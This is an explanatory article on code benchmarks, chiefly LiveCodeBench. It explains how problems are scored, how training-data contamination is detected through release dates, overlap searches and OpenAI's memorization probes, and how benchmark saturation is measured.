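# Contamination, saturation and filtering by model solve rate in code benchmarks

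## How code benchmarks are built and scored

A code benchmark is a collection of programming problems used to measure how well large language models write working programs. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people use the scores to choose between models. A benchmark that separated strong models from weak ones in 2023 may be of little use for comparing the models of 2026. Builders often respond by running current models on candidate problems and removing the ones those models solve. The effect of this filtering depends on where the problems come from and how the scoring works.

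### From a written problem to a score

A problem consists of a statement in ordinary language and a set of tests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, gives a small example. The statement asks for a function that takes a list of positive integers and returns the total number of times its most frequent values occur. For the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, the answer is 4, because the most frequent values are 3 and 4 and each occurs twice. The model receives the statement with a few worked examples and writes a program. Grading software then runs the program on other inputs and compares each output with a stored answer. A program that counted how many values tie for most frequent would fail, because it would return 2 for this list instead of 4.

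Hidden tests are inputs and expected answers that the model never receives. They catch programs that handle the printed examples but fail on most other inputs. In LiveCodeBench, a program has to pass every hidden test within a time limit. The experiments in *Agents that Matter* (2026) allowed 6 seconds per test, while NVIDIA's *LiveCodeBench* package allows 3, one of several changes that make the evaluation faster. More tests catch more faulty programs but take longer to run. When Jain and colleagues varied the number of hidden inputs per problem from 0 to 100, scores dropped quickly at first and settled at around 20 inputs. Their problems have 17 tests on average.

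Comparing outputs with a stored answer can fail a correct program when a problem has several right answers, and the failure counts against the model. Builders try to exclude such problems, and Jain and colleagues searched the problem statements for keywords that signal them, but some remained. *GVS5H* (2026) identifies four in its sample of LiveCodeBench problems, none of them among the eleven that the benchmark's maintainers had already listed.

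### Pass@1 and solve rate

A language model's output is partly random, so two attempts at the same problem can produce different programs, one right and one wrong. Evaluators therefore often run several attempts per problem. These runs yield two quantities that are easy to confuse.

*Pass@1* belongs to a model. It is the share of problems the model solves on a single attempt, often averaged over several attempts to reduce the luck involved. *Solve rate* belongs to a problem. It is the share of attempts on that one problem that pass, either for one model or pooled over several. If a model makes *k* attempts at each of *N* problems and passes *c*ᵢ of them on problem *i*, its solve rate on that problem is *c*ᵢ/*k*, and its pass@1 is the average of its solve rates:

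pass@1 = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ/*k*)

Take an invented benchmark of three problems, with two models making four attempts at each.

| | Model A passes | Model B passes | Solve rate, A | Solve rate, B | Solve rate, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Problem 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Problem 3 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| **Pass@1** | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | **50%** | **50%** | |

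The models tie at 50% but have different strengths: Model A never solves Problem 3, while Model B solves it three times out of four. Pooling their results also hides this difference, because Problems 2 and 3 have the same pooled solve rate even though both models sometimes solve Problem 2 and only Model B ever solves Problem 3. Filtering by Model A's results will keep Problem 3, but filtering by Model B's may well drop it.

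A solve rate from a handful of attempts is also a rough estimate. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving a problem will fail all of four independent attempts about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), making the problem look impossible for it. With ten attempts, the number Jain and colleagues use, that happens about 6% of the time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) averages over eight attempts. Some evaluators also report pass@5, which credits a problem if at least one of five attempts succeeds. It is normally higher than pass@1, and the two are not comparable.

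### Programming contests as a source of problems

Competitive programming is a sport in which people solve algorithmic problems against the clock. A contest opens at a set time, every participant gets the same problems, and an automatic judge runs the submitted programs on hidden tests. The judge also limits running time and memory, so a correct program can still fail if it is too slow. In the Codeforces contests that *A-ProS* (2026) draws on, the limits are typically 1–2 seconds and 256 megabytes.

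*A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) includes a typical AtCoder problem. A shop sells three kinds of cake, each cake has a deliciousness score, and a customer wants one cake of each kind. The task is to list the best combinations in order. With a thousand cakes of each kind there are a billion combinations, so a program that computes them all will exceed the time limit, and the contestant has to find a way to skip most of them.

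Three websites supply most of the contest problems that matter here.

- LeetCode is a site where people practise for job interviews in software. It runs weekly and biweekly contests and labels its problems easy, medium or hard.
- AtCoder is a Japanese contest site. Its contests range from beginner rounds to rounds for advanced Olympiad competitors.
- Codeforces is among the largest contest platforms, according to *A Showdown of ChatGPT vs DeepSeek in Solving Programming Tasks* (2025). It sorts contests into divisions by the skill of the participants and gives each problem a numerical difficulty rating.

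Benchmark builders take problems written for human contestants. On Codeforces, experienced contestants write most of the rounds and a coordinator from the site reviews their drafts. AtCoder and LeetCode use a mix of staff and outside writers. Thousands of people then attempt the problems, which tends to expose unclear wording, and the sites can use their results to rate difficulty.

That saves builders a lot of work, and the grading needs no human reader. Builders relied on this well before LiveCodeBench. APPS, a benchmark from 2021, has more than 130,000 test cases, and the later CodeContests has 13,328 training problems and 165 test problems, according to *MAS-OPD* (2026).

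Contest problems also have release dates. A problem is normally not public before its contest, so a model whose training data stops earlier is unlikely to have been trained on it. The *training cutoff* is the date after which the developer added nothing to a model's training data. An evaluator who knows the cutoff can restrict the test to a *time window*, a range of release dates, that starts after it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the cutoff as September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and December 2024 for Kimi-K2-0905, so a fair comparison of the two would use problems from January 2025 onwards. When a developer has not published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is more cautious because training must have ended by then.

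### What is in LiveCodeBench

Jain and colleagues at UC Berkeley, MIT and Cornell designed LiveCodeBench to use those dates. Their software collects problems from the three sites and records each problem's contest date. It skips problems that rely on images and tries to skip those that require a back-and-forth exchange with the judge. LiveCodeBench also has tasks in which a model repairs a faulty program or predicts an output, but people who quote "a LiveCodeBench score" nearly always mean the score for writing a program from a problem statement.

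The paper breaks down the second release, which has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024:

| | AtCoder | LeetCode | Codeforces | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 | 79 | 4 | 182 |
| Medium | 91 | 113 | 2 | 206 |
| Hard | 77 | 43 | 3 | 123 |
| Total | 267 | 235 | 9 | 511 |
| Average tests per problem | 15.6 | 19.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 |

Jain and colleagues found Codeforces problems much harder than the others, even in the two lowest divisions, and included only a few. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, so the benchmark uses them directly. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, and Codeforces cuts long tests short on its pages. For LeetCode, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write small programs that generate test inputs, and they checked those inputs against solutions they knew to be correct. For Codeforces, they built the generators partly by hand. Nearly half of the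 problems in this release therefore rely largely on tests that the contest site did not write.

LiveCodeBench bases its easy, medium and hard labels on the sites' own ratings. It keeps LeetCode's labels unchanged. For AtCoder, it uses only beginner contests and labels problems easy below 200, medium from 200 up to 400, and hard from 400 to 500, excluding anything above 500. For Codeforces, easy is 800, medium is above 800 and up to 1000, and hard is above 1000 and up to 1300, on a scale that runs to 3500. Problems labeled "hard" are therefore well short of what a serious competitor would find hard. LiveCodeBench caps the difficulty because the models of 2024 scored close to zero on harder problems, which made those problems useless for comparing them.

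Those models' scores varied widely by difficulty label. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 88.3% on easy problems, 33.2% on medium and 4.2% on hard. The paper gives GPT-4o's total as 41.9%, the plain average of the three figures, so each difficulty level counts equally however many problems it has. The window for that test held 125 easy, 136 medium and 88 hard problems, and weighting each problem equally would have raised the total to about 45.6%.

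Each numbered release contains everything in the one before it. The documentation from NVIDIA lists six:

| Release | Last month covered | Total problems | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2024 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | May 2024 | 511 | 111 |
| 3 | July 2024 | 612 | 101 |
| 4 | September 2024 | 713 | 101 |
| 5 | January 2025 | 880 | 167 |
| 6 | April 2025 | 1,055 | 175 |

All six LiveCodeBench releases start with problems from May 2023. There seems to be no seventh. The *LiveCodeBench* article on systems-analysis.ru, which tracks the official repository, listed no later release as of 10 July 2026, and *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (November 2026) still uses the sixth. The updates appear to have stopped, and for a model with a training cutoff after April 2025, LiveCodeBench has no problems newer than the cutoff. LiveCodeBench Pro, which contains later problems, is a separate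 benchmark by a different group.

The same version number can refer to different sets of problems. In the software, "release_v5" means all 880 problems up to the fifth release, while "v5" means only the 167 added in that release. Evaluators also use "v6" in different ways. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, uses it for the full set of more than 1,000 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses it for 454 problems from August 2024 onwards, and *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* uses only the 131 from February to April 2025. Of those 131 problems, 61 (47%) are labelled hard, compared with 24% in the second release. A model could therefore score lower on the recent problems than on the full set even if it had seen none of them before.

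### Other kinds of code benchmark, and how scores mislead

Contest problems fall between two other types of benchmark task in scale. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 short, self-contained exercises, each solved by writing a single Python function. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses whole projects and tests whether a model can resolve real issues, such as bug reports, from the code-hosting site GitHub. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench* page treats this as a different task from contest problems.

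A score on any of these benchmarks can mislead because of contamination or saturation. *Contamination* means that the model's training data included the problems or their solutions, so the model is partly repeating what it learned and its score overstates how well it would do on new work. Jain and colleagues saw signs of this in LiveCodeBench's own LeetCode problems. *Saturation* means that the best models all solve nearly every problem, so the gaps between their scores are too small to mean much. Vals AI gives this as the reason it no longer runs LiveCodeBench on new models. The top score on its *LiveCodeBench* page was 90.52% on 1 September 2026.

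## Contamination: when a model has seen the problems

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of chosen examples, such as programming problems with good solutions. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training rewards programs that pass tests. Benchmark problems can enter the training data at any stage, and their effect on the model's score depends on what the model saw and how often.

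### Degrees of contamination

In the simplest case, the pretraining data includes a web page that reproduces the problem word for word. A single copy may have little effect on a model's score. Researchers trained the Hubble models in pairs, inserting benchmark questions a known number of times into the pretraining text of only one model in each pair. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* re-analysed the published scores and found that one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. Those benchmarks test general knowledge and common sense, so the figures may not apply to code.

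Seeing a problem's solution in training probably helps a model more than seeing its statement. After a Codeforces contest ends, the contestants' programs become public, and organisers often publish an editorial, a written explanation of how to solve each problem. A model trained on these has seen the answers, even if it hasn't seen the problem statements. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues point out in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* that this exposure is easy to miss, because people may publish solution programs without copying the problem.

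Fine-tuning data can also contain near copies of benchmark problems, because the people who build each draw on the same tutorials and contest sites. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) grades how close a training problem comes to a benchmark problem. If the benchmark problem is to find the largest number in a list, a training problem with the same task in other words is "functionally identical", and one that also requires the number's position is "nearly identical". The loosest grade, "shared logic", covers problems with different goals but the same core method.

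The reinforcement learning training set in *ReMaRL* (2026) contained a near-duplicate of HumanEval problem 117. The researchers removed it and set aside 156 suspect training problems in all, but they warn that many of these may be common beginner exercises rather than leaks.

At the "shared logic" end, contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. Human programmers also improve by solving related problems, which isn't considered cheating. When Di and colleagues compare their detector with others, they use a broad definition that counts shared logic as contamination. A narrower definition would include only problems whose solutions are interchangeable or nearly so.

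### Overfitting to a style of problem

A model can also score well on a benchmark because its training concentrated on that style of problem, even if it never saw the problems themselves. This is overfitting, and testing on new problems in the same style will not detect it.

Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on the easy LiveCodeBench problems with their scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Some models did much better on HumanEval+. A small DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, for example, solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Most of the models with this gap were fine-tuned versions of open models, while base models and commercial models scored similarly on both. Contamination could account for part of the gap, because HumanEval is old and public.

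*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same LiveCodeBench problems in twelve programming languages. On problems from February to May 2025, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% in Python, 44.2% in C++ and 2.8% in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust. Each problem calls for the same algorithm in every language, so the Nemotron model's low score in Rust suggests that its training relied heavily on Python.

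### The time-window test

Contest dates allow a simple test for contamination, which works as follows.

1. Take problems with known release dates, some from before the model's training cutoff and some from after it.
2. Run the model on all of them with the same prompt, number of attempts and tests.
3. Compute pass@1 for each month, or for one time window on each side of the cutoff.
4. Look for a sharp drop at the cutoff.
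5. Repeat with models that have other cutoffs, to check that the drop moves with the cutoff and does not belong to the calendar.

Jain and colleagues ran this test in 2024, on models that are now long out of date. The clearest result came from DeepSeek-Base-33B, whose pass@1 on LeetCode fell from about 60% on problems released in May 2023 to about 0% on problems released in September, the month in which DeepSeek released its models. "Base" means that the model had only been pretrained, so the older problems were probably in the pretraining data. Any model built on it would inherit this contamination, and the instruction-tuned version did show the same drop.

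OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems released from November 2023, its stated cutoff, than on earlier ones. Mistral's code model Codestral scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. The scores of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models did not change drastically across release months.

These drops appeared on LeetCode, while AtCoder scores stayed fairly level from month to month, with the possible exception of May and June 2023. A general decline in the models' ability on newer problems would have shown up on both sites. The most likely explanation is that the training data held many LeetCode solutions and few from AtCoder. Contamination is therefore specific to a model and a particular group of problems, and averaging scores across sites can make a large effect on one site look moderate.

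Some of these drops are stronger evidence of contamination than others. LiveCodeBench had only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so a score can easily move ten points by chance. A fall from 60% to zero is far outside that range, but a somewhat harder batch of problems could have produced Codestral's 8-point fall.

### Whether harder problems could explain the drop

Contest problems get harder or easier over time, so a drop in scores at the cutoff may have nothing to do with memory. This explanation seems unlikely for DeepSeek, because if LeetCode's problems had suddenly become much harder in September 2023, the other models' scores should have dropped in the same month. GPT-4o's scores dropped in November, and several models had no drop.

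*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* puts numbers on this argument by adding a control, a group of models whose training ended after all the problems in the comparison. For these models, nothing changes at the cutoff of the model under test. Any difference in their scores on either side of that date should therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems. The calculation subtracts one drop from the other:

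excess drop = (score before − score after, tested model) − (score before − score after, control)

Suppose the tested model falls from 50% to 35% and the control from 80% to 74%. The excess drop is 15 − 6 = 9 points.

With 160 days of LiveCodeBench problems on each side of the cutoff, the excess was 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was six months later. Neither model showed a significant excess at any of the other dates tested. Separating easy, medium and hard problems barely changed GPT-4o's excess, which was 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.6), but it reduced Claude's to 7.9 points, with an interval that just included zero. Changes in difficulty therefore cannot explain GPT-4o's result, and the evidence of contamination is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

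Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite the statements of the 400 problems in the first LiveCodeBench release so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on original problems published after their training cutoffs, but this decline was no longer clear on the rewritten versions. If the later problems had needed harder algorithms, the decline should have remained after the rewriting. The result supports contamination as the cause of the original decline, although rewriting may also have made some statements harder or easier to follow.

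The same result weakens the time-window test, because a contaminated model can pass it. Zhang and colleagues checked this with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data is public. For each of 40 scientific papers in that data, they wrote a fill-in-the-blank question using the abstract's own words and a new problem based on the paper. They then estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the new problems, although the model had trained on all 40 papers.

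A drop in score at the cutoff is decent evidence of contamination, but a level score is weak evidence either way. This matters because more recent models usually show level scores. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* found an excess drop of 0.5 points for GPT-5 Mini and −0.2 for Kimi-K2-0905, both indistinguishable from zero. The figure for GPT-5 was −11.9 points, because the control models did much better on the later problems relative to GPT-5. That breaks the assumption that difficulty affects the tested model and the controls equally, so the result isn't evidence for or against contamination.

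*InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, also reports only gradual changes for six newer model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But it averages over all problems from a given year onwards, which would make a sudden drop within a year look more gradual.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

Before LiveCodeBench, Roberts and colleagues had used training cutoffs in a similar way and had also measured how widely each problem had spread online. They took Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. Widely copied problems should be more common in training data, so a contaminated model should do better on them, but only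 if they came out before its cutoff.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted success from a problem's difficulty rating and its GitHub count, with separate estimates before and after the cutoff. On Codeforces, success meant the share of test cases a program passed, a more lenient measure than pass@1. For GPT-4, whose cutoff was September 2021, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds on Project Euler. Those increases would raise a 50% chance of success to about 51% and 60%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the increases in odds were smaller, at 2.5% and 27.7%.

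After the cutoff, the link between GitHub count and success was no longer statistically significant. On Project Euler, the link could not be measured because none of the models solved any of the 73 problems released after September 2021.

Difficulty is unlikely to explain the link with GitHub counts, even if people copy easy problems more often. The statistical model already included difficulty ratings, and easy problems should have stayed easy after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues also found no significant change in the mix of topics and difficulty ratings after the cutoff. The evidence from newer problems is weaker because they have had less time to spread on GitHub, which makes any link harder to detect. The before and after estimates were clearly separated only for GPT-4. A more direct test of memory was also less convincing, since the models were no better at giving the titles of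 problems that appeared on GitHub more often.

### Where dated problems stop protecting a benchmark

Every version of this test relies on the model's training cutoff, and cutoffs are approximate. Developers usually give only a month. Jain and colleagues put GPT-4o's cutoff in November 2023, while *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* uses October. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its official cutoff.

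Later training stages make this worse. A published cutoff may describe only the pretraining data, while the developer collects newer problems for reinforcement learning. Contest problems suit this well because they can be graded automatically. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data Difficulty*, assembled 13,300 contest problems for training and favoured recent and difficult ones, which benchmark builders also look for.

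A dated benchmark also needs new problems to stay ahead of training data, and LiveCodeBench has none from after April 2025. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* lists a cutoff of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. For such models, all of LiveCodeBench's problems predate the cutoff, as HumanEval's do, so scores on problems from before and after the cutoff can't be compared.

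### How much training data overlaps with LiveCodeBench

When the training data is available, researchers can search it for benchmark problems. Li and colleagues compared their AtCoder training problems with the sixth LiveCodeBench release, using a similarity score based on shared runs of 16 words or word fragments. About 3% of the training problems scored above their limit of 0.22, and none was identical to a LiveCodeBench problem. They used the same limit to screen overlapping problems out of all their training data.

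*X-Coder* (2026) reports even less overlap in OpenCodeReasoning, a large public training set from NVIDIA that includes older contest problems. Only one problem in the fifth-release window shared more than a tenth of its 13-word runs with a training problem, and none in the sixth-release window did.

Low figures like these rule out wholesale copying, but searches for shared wording miss paraphrases. To measure how many, Di and colleagues hand-labelled 540 pairs of benchmark and training problems, using HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and a third benchmark, MBPP. A standard word-matching search found 58% of the related pairs, and 43% of the pairs it flagged were unrelated. Their own method, in which a language model compares what the two problems ask for, found 91% with few false alarms. The related pairs include those graded "shared logic", which word matching was not designed to catch.

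A search by meaning can give very different results. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the public training data of the Olmo models for problems that ask for the same thing as a benchmark problem in different words. For 75.9% of the Codeforces problems it checked, at least one of the 100 closest training examples was such a duplicate. The true share is probably higher, because the search stopped at 100.

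The 3% and 75.9% figures are compatible because they cover different benchmarks and training data, and they count different things. One counts training problems worded like benchmark problems, and the other counts benchmark problems that match a training problem in meaning. Neither figure measures how much contamination raised a model's score. Both come from open training sets, and the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish theirs.

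### OpenAI's probes of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers who don't have a model's training data can still prompt the model to test what it has memorized. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a large effort of this kind. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers checked. The reference solution to each problem is the change that fixed the original issue.

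OpenAI first saw signs of contamination when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, in some cases because the tests checked for details missing from the problem statement. One of these problems, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting was probably introduced around Django version 4.1, which the problem did not mention.

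OpenAI then automated the search. GPT-5 received each problem's identifier, statement, reference solution and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details from a target model and could change its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much the target model revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

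| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The identifier of a Django problem and part of its description | The file, the method and the exact condition added by the fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier of a problem from the astronomy library Astropy and its topic, with a request for the code and the comment above it | The file, the method, the comment word for word and the four lines of code that the fix changed |
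| Gemini 3 Flash | The identifier of a Django problem and nothing else about it | Details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames |

These examples vary in strength. A good programmer could guess most of the two-line fix in the GPT-5.2 example from the description the model was given, which was that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. The check for a missing password, which is in both the real fix and the model's answer, is harder to guess. Claude's word-for-word recall is very hard to explain as guessing, but the comment and the code were already in Astropy before the fix deleted them, so they prove only that the model had seen that file. Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence, because an identifier made of a project name and a number gives no hint of what the problem is about.

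OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, so the probes show that contamination exists but not how much it affected the scores. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same probes found fewer and milder cases. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because of faulty problems, not contamination.

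### Why a high solve rate cannot separate memory from skill

All of these methods need something besides the score: a date, a control model, the training data or a model's own recitation. The score alone is not enough, as a simple calculation makes clear. Suppose a model recalls the solutions to a share *m* of the problems and works out each of the others with probability *s*. Then:

pass@1 = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

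Two models can both score 80% on a benchmark if one works out 80% of the problems without recalling any, and the other recalls 75% and can work out only a fifth of the rest (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8). On new problems, the first would still score 80%, but the second would score 20%.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* proves that, without outside information, a model's score on problems from before its cutoff cannot be used to determine how much contamination inflated it. A score of 80% is compatible with any inflation from 0 to 80 points, and testing on more problems does not narrow the range. More attempts at each problem do not help either, because we would expect a model to pass ten times out of ten whether it finds the problem easy or has memorized the answer.

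A low solve rate doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen a problem, since the model may have seen it once in training and still fail it. A filter based on solve rates therefore cannot identify which problems are contaminated. It removes both hard problems that all the models have memorised and easy problems that none of them has seen, and it keeps problems that were in the training data but that the models still fail. If the models have memorised different problems, the filter can also change how they compare.

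## Saturation: when scores stop separating models

A benchmark can stop being useful even if no model has seen its problems. Every leading model would solve fifty new exercises written today if they were as easy as reversing a word or adding up a list. The scores would be genuine but would not help anyone choose between the models.

### Saturation, high scores and human parity

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but well below the limit, it calls the benchmark stagnant. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when a better model scores clearly higher, but a saturated one leaves little room for that.

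SvelteBench, which tests code for the web framework Svelte, is an extreme case. Of the 286 models on its leaderboard, 39 have a pass@1 of 100.0%. One of them is Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra ranks 41st with 98.9%.

A benchmark with high scores can still separate models if it has enough problems, so high scores alone don't show saturation. On a benchmark of 10,000 problems, scores of 99% and 97% are about ten standard errors apart, where the standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves the difference between two scores. With 100 problems, the same gap would be only about one standard error.

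A benchmark can also remain useful after models match people on it. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on the 2025 problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school students. It scored 502 out of 600, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, with 50 submissions per problem, the same limit human contestants have. When ten models each had a single attempt at the same problems, their scores still ranged from 21.7% to 66.0%.

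Contamination is a separate problem, and it can even make a benchmark look better at separating models. In the previous section's example, a model that had memorised three quarters of a benchmark scored 80%, while an equally skilled model that had memorised nothing would score 20%. That 60-point gap reflects only what the first model memorised.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea of close scores into a number between 0 and 1. For a benchmark with *n* problems, the calculation uses the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅:

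1. Estimate the standard error of the difference: SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]
2. Divide the gap by it: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE
3. Convert the result into the index: *S* = exp(−*R*²)

*S* is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues describe values of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

The usual formula for a standard error divides by *n*, but the researchers divided by √*n* because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen problems to hundreds of thousands. Dividing by *n* would have made the largest benchmarks look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. As a result, the 1,055 problems of LiveCodeBench count as about 32.

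On 1 September 2026, the top five scores on Vals AI's LiveCodeBench leaderboard ranged from 88.65% to 90.52%. The gap is 1.87 points and the estimated standard error is 7.6 points, so *R* is about 0.25 and *S* is about 0.94. The top five would have to span about 4.8 points for *S* to fall below 0.7. With the usual formula, the standard error is only 1.3 points and *S* drops to 0.14, which counts as low. The gap is still only 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. The top five are hard to tell apart with either standard error, but the index depends heavily on a judgement about how to count problems.

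The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. It uses the best score so far as the benchmark's limit, so five models that all score 20% get the same *S* of 1 as five that all score 100%. Readers still have to look at the scores to tell whether a benchmark is saturated or progress on it has stalled.

### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that developers report often or researchers cite widely. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of them, including 14 at 0.9 or above. When the researchers replaced √*n* with *n*, the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from very low to very high saturation. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore much more secure than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

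Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was high for 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a regression on many properties, age and the number of problems, *n*, were the most consistent predictors. The link with size is partly automatic because the formula includes *n*, so if two benchmarks have the same gap between the first and fifth models, the one with more problems gets the lower index.

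Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, though, and the study could not fully separate the effects of age and expertise. Expert curation may well help, since experts can write problems that are hard for reasons a crowd worker would not think of, but the evidence is modest.

Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit, but the result is plausible because secrecy makes it harder for a model to train on the problems without stopping later models from becoming good enough to solve them.

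### Why LiveCodeBench saturated

Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench for much weaker models. GPT-4's average rating on Codeforces was 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. The rating limits described earlier, 500 on AtCoder and 1300 on Codeforces, excluded problems that nearly every model would have failed. Including those problems would have made the models' total scores more similar.

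This worked well in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo led DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with 4.3 points on HumanEval+.

Codeforces ratings help explain why the limits became a problem. Contestants and problems share a scale, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. The standard Elo formula, which comes from chess, extends this to other ratings:

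chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem's rating − contestant's rating) / 400))

A model rated 392 has about a 0.5% chance of solving a problem rated 1300. A model rated 2116, the rating OpenAI's o4-mini-high reached in 2025, has about a 99% chance. In little more than two years, leading models went from almost never solving LiveCodeBench's hardest Codeforces problems to almost always solving them. This is only a rough guide to the whole benchmark, because few of its problems come from Codeforces and the other two sites it draws from use different difficulty scales.

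*BenchEvolver* (2026) reports that by June 2026, frontier models solved more than 99% of the newest easy problems and averaged more than 90% across the difficulty levels. Vals AI found models near-perfect on easy problems, good on medium ones and weakest on hard ones. Nearly all the remaining differences between strong models therefore come from the harder problems.

The top 20 models on the Vals AI leaderboard are within 3.8 points of each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scores 86.61%, ahead of the larger GPT-5 (85.91%) and the later GPT-5.5 (85.30%).

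Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash score within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench, but each model's score differs by more than 5 points between evaluators. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page gives 91.7% for Pro and 90.8% for Flash, while Vals AI gives 86.41% and 85.59%. Both companies put Pro slightly ahead, but a reader who took one score from each company could easily get the order of two models wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy evaluation.

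### LiveCodeBench Pro: problems from harder contests

One response to saturation is to collect harder problems. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench Pro* from 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team contest for university students. They left out LeetCode because they considered its problems too easy and especially prone to contamination. They collected each problem during its contest, before solutions appeared online, and used only contests that release their full hidden tests afterwards.

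LiveCodeBench Pro bases its difficulty tiers on Codeforces ratings. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, medium ones between 2000 and 3000, and hard ones above 3000. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard problems. Every Codeforces problem that LiveCodeBench allows, including those it labels hard, would count as easy in LiveCodeBench Pro.

The results published in June 2025 included these:

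| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

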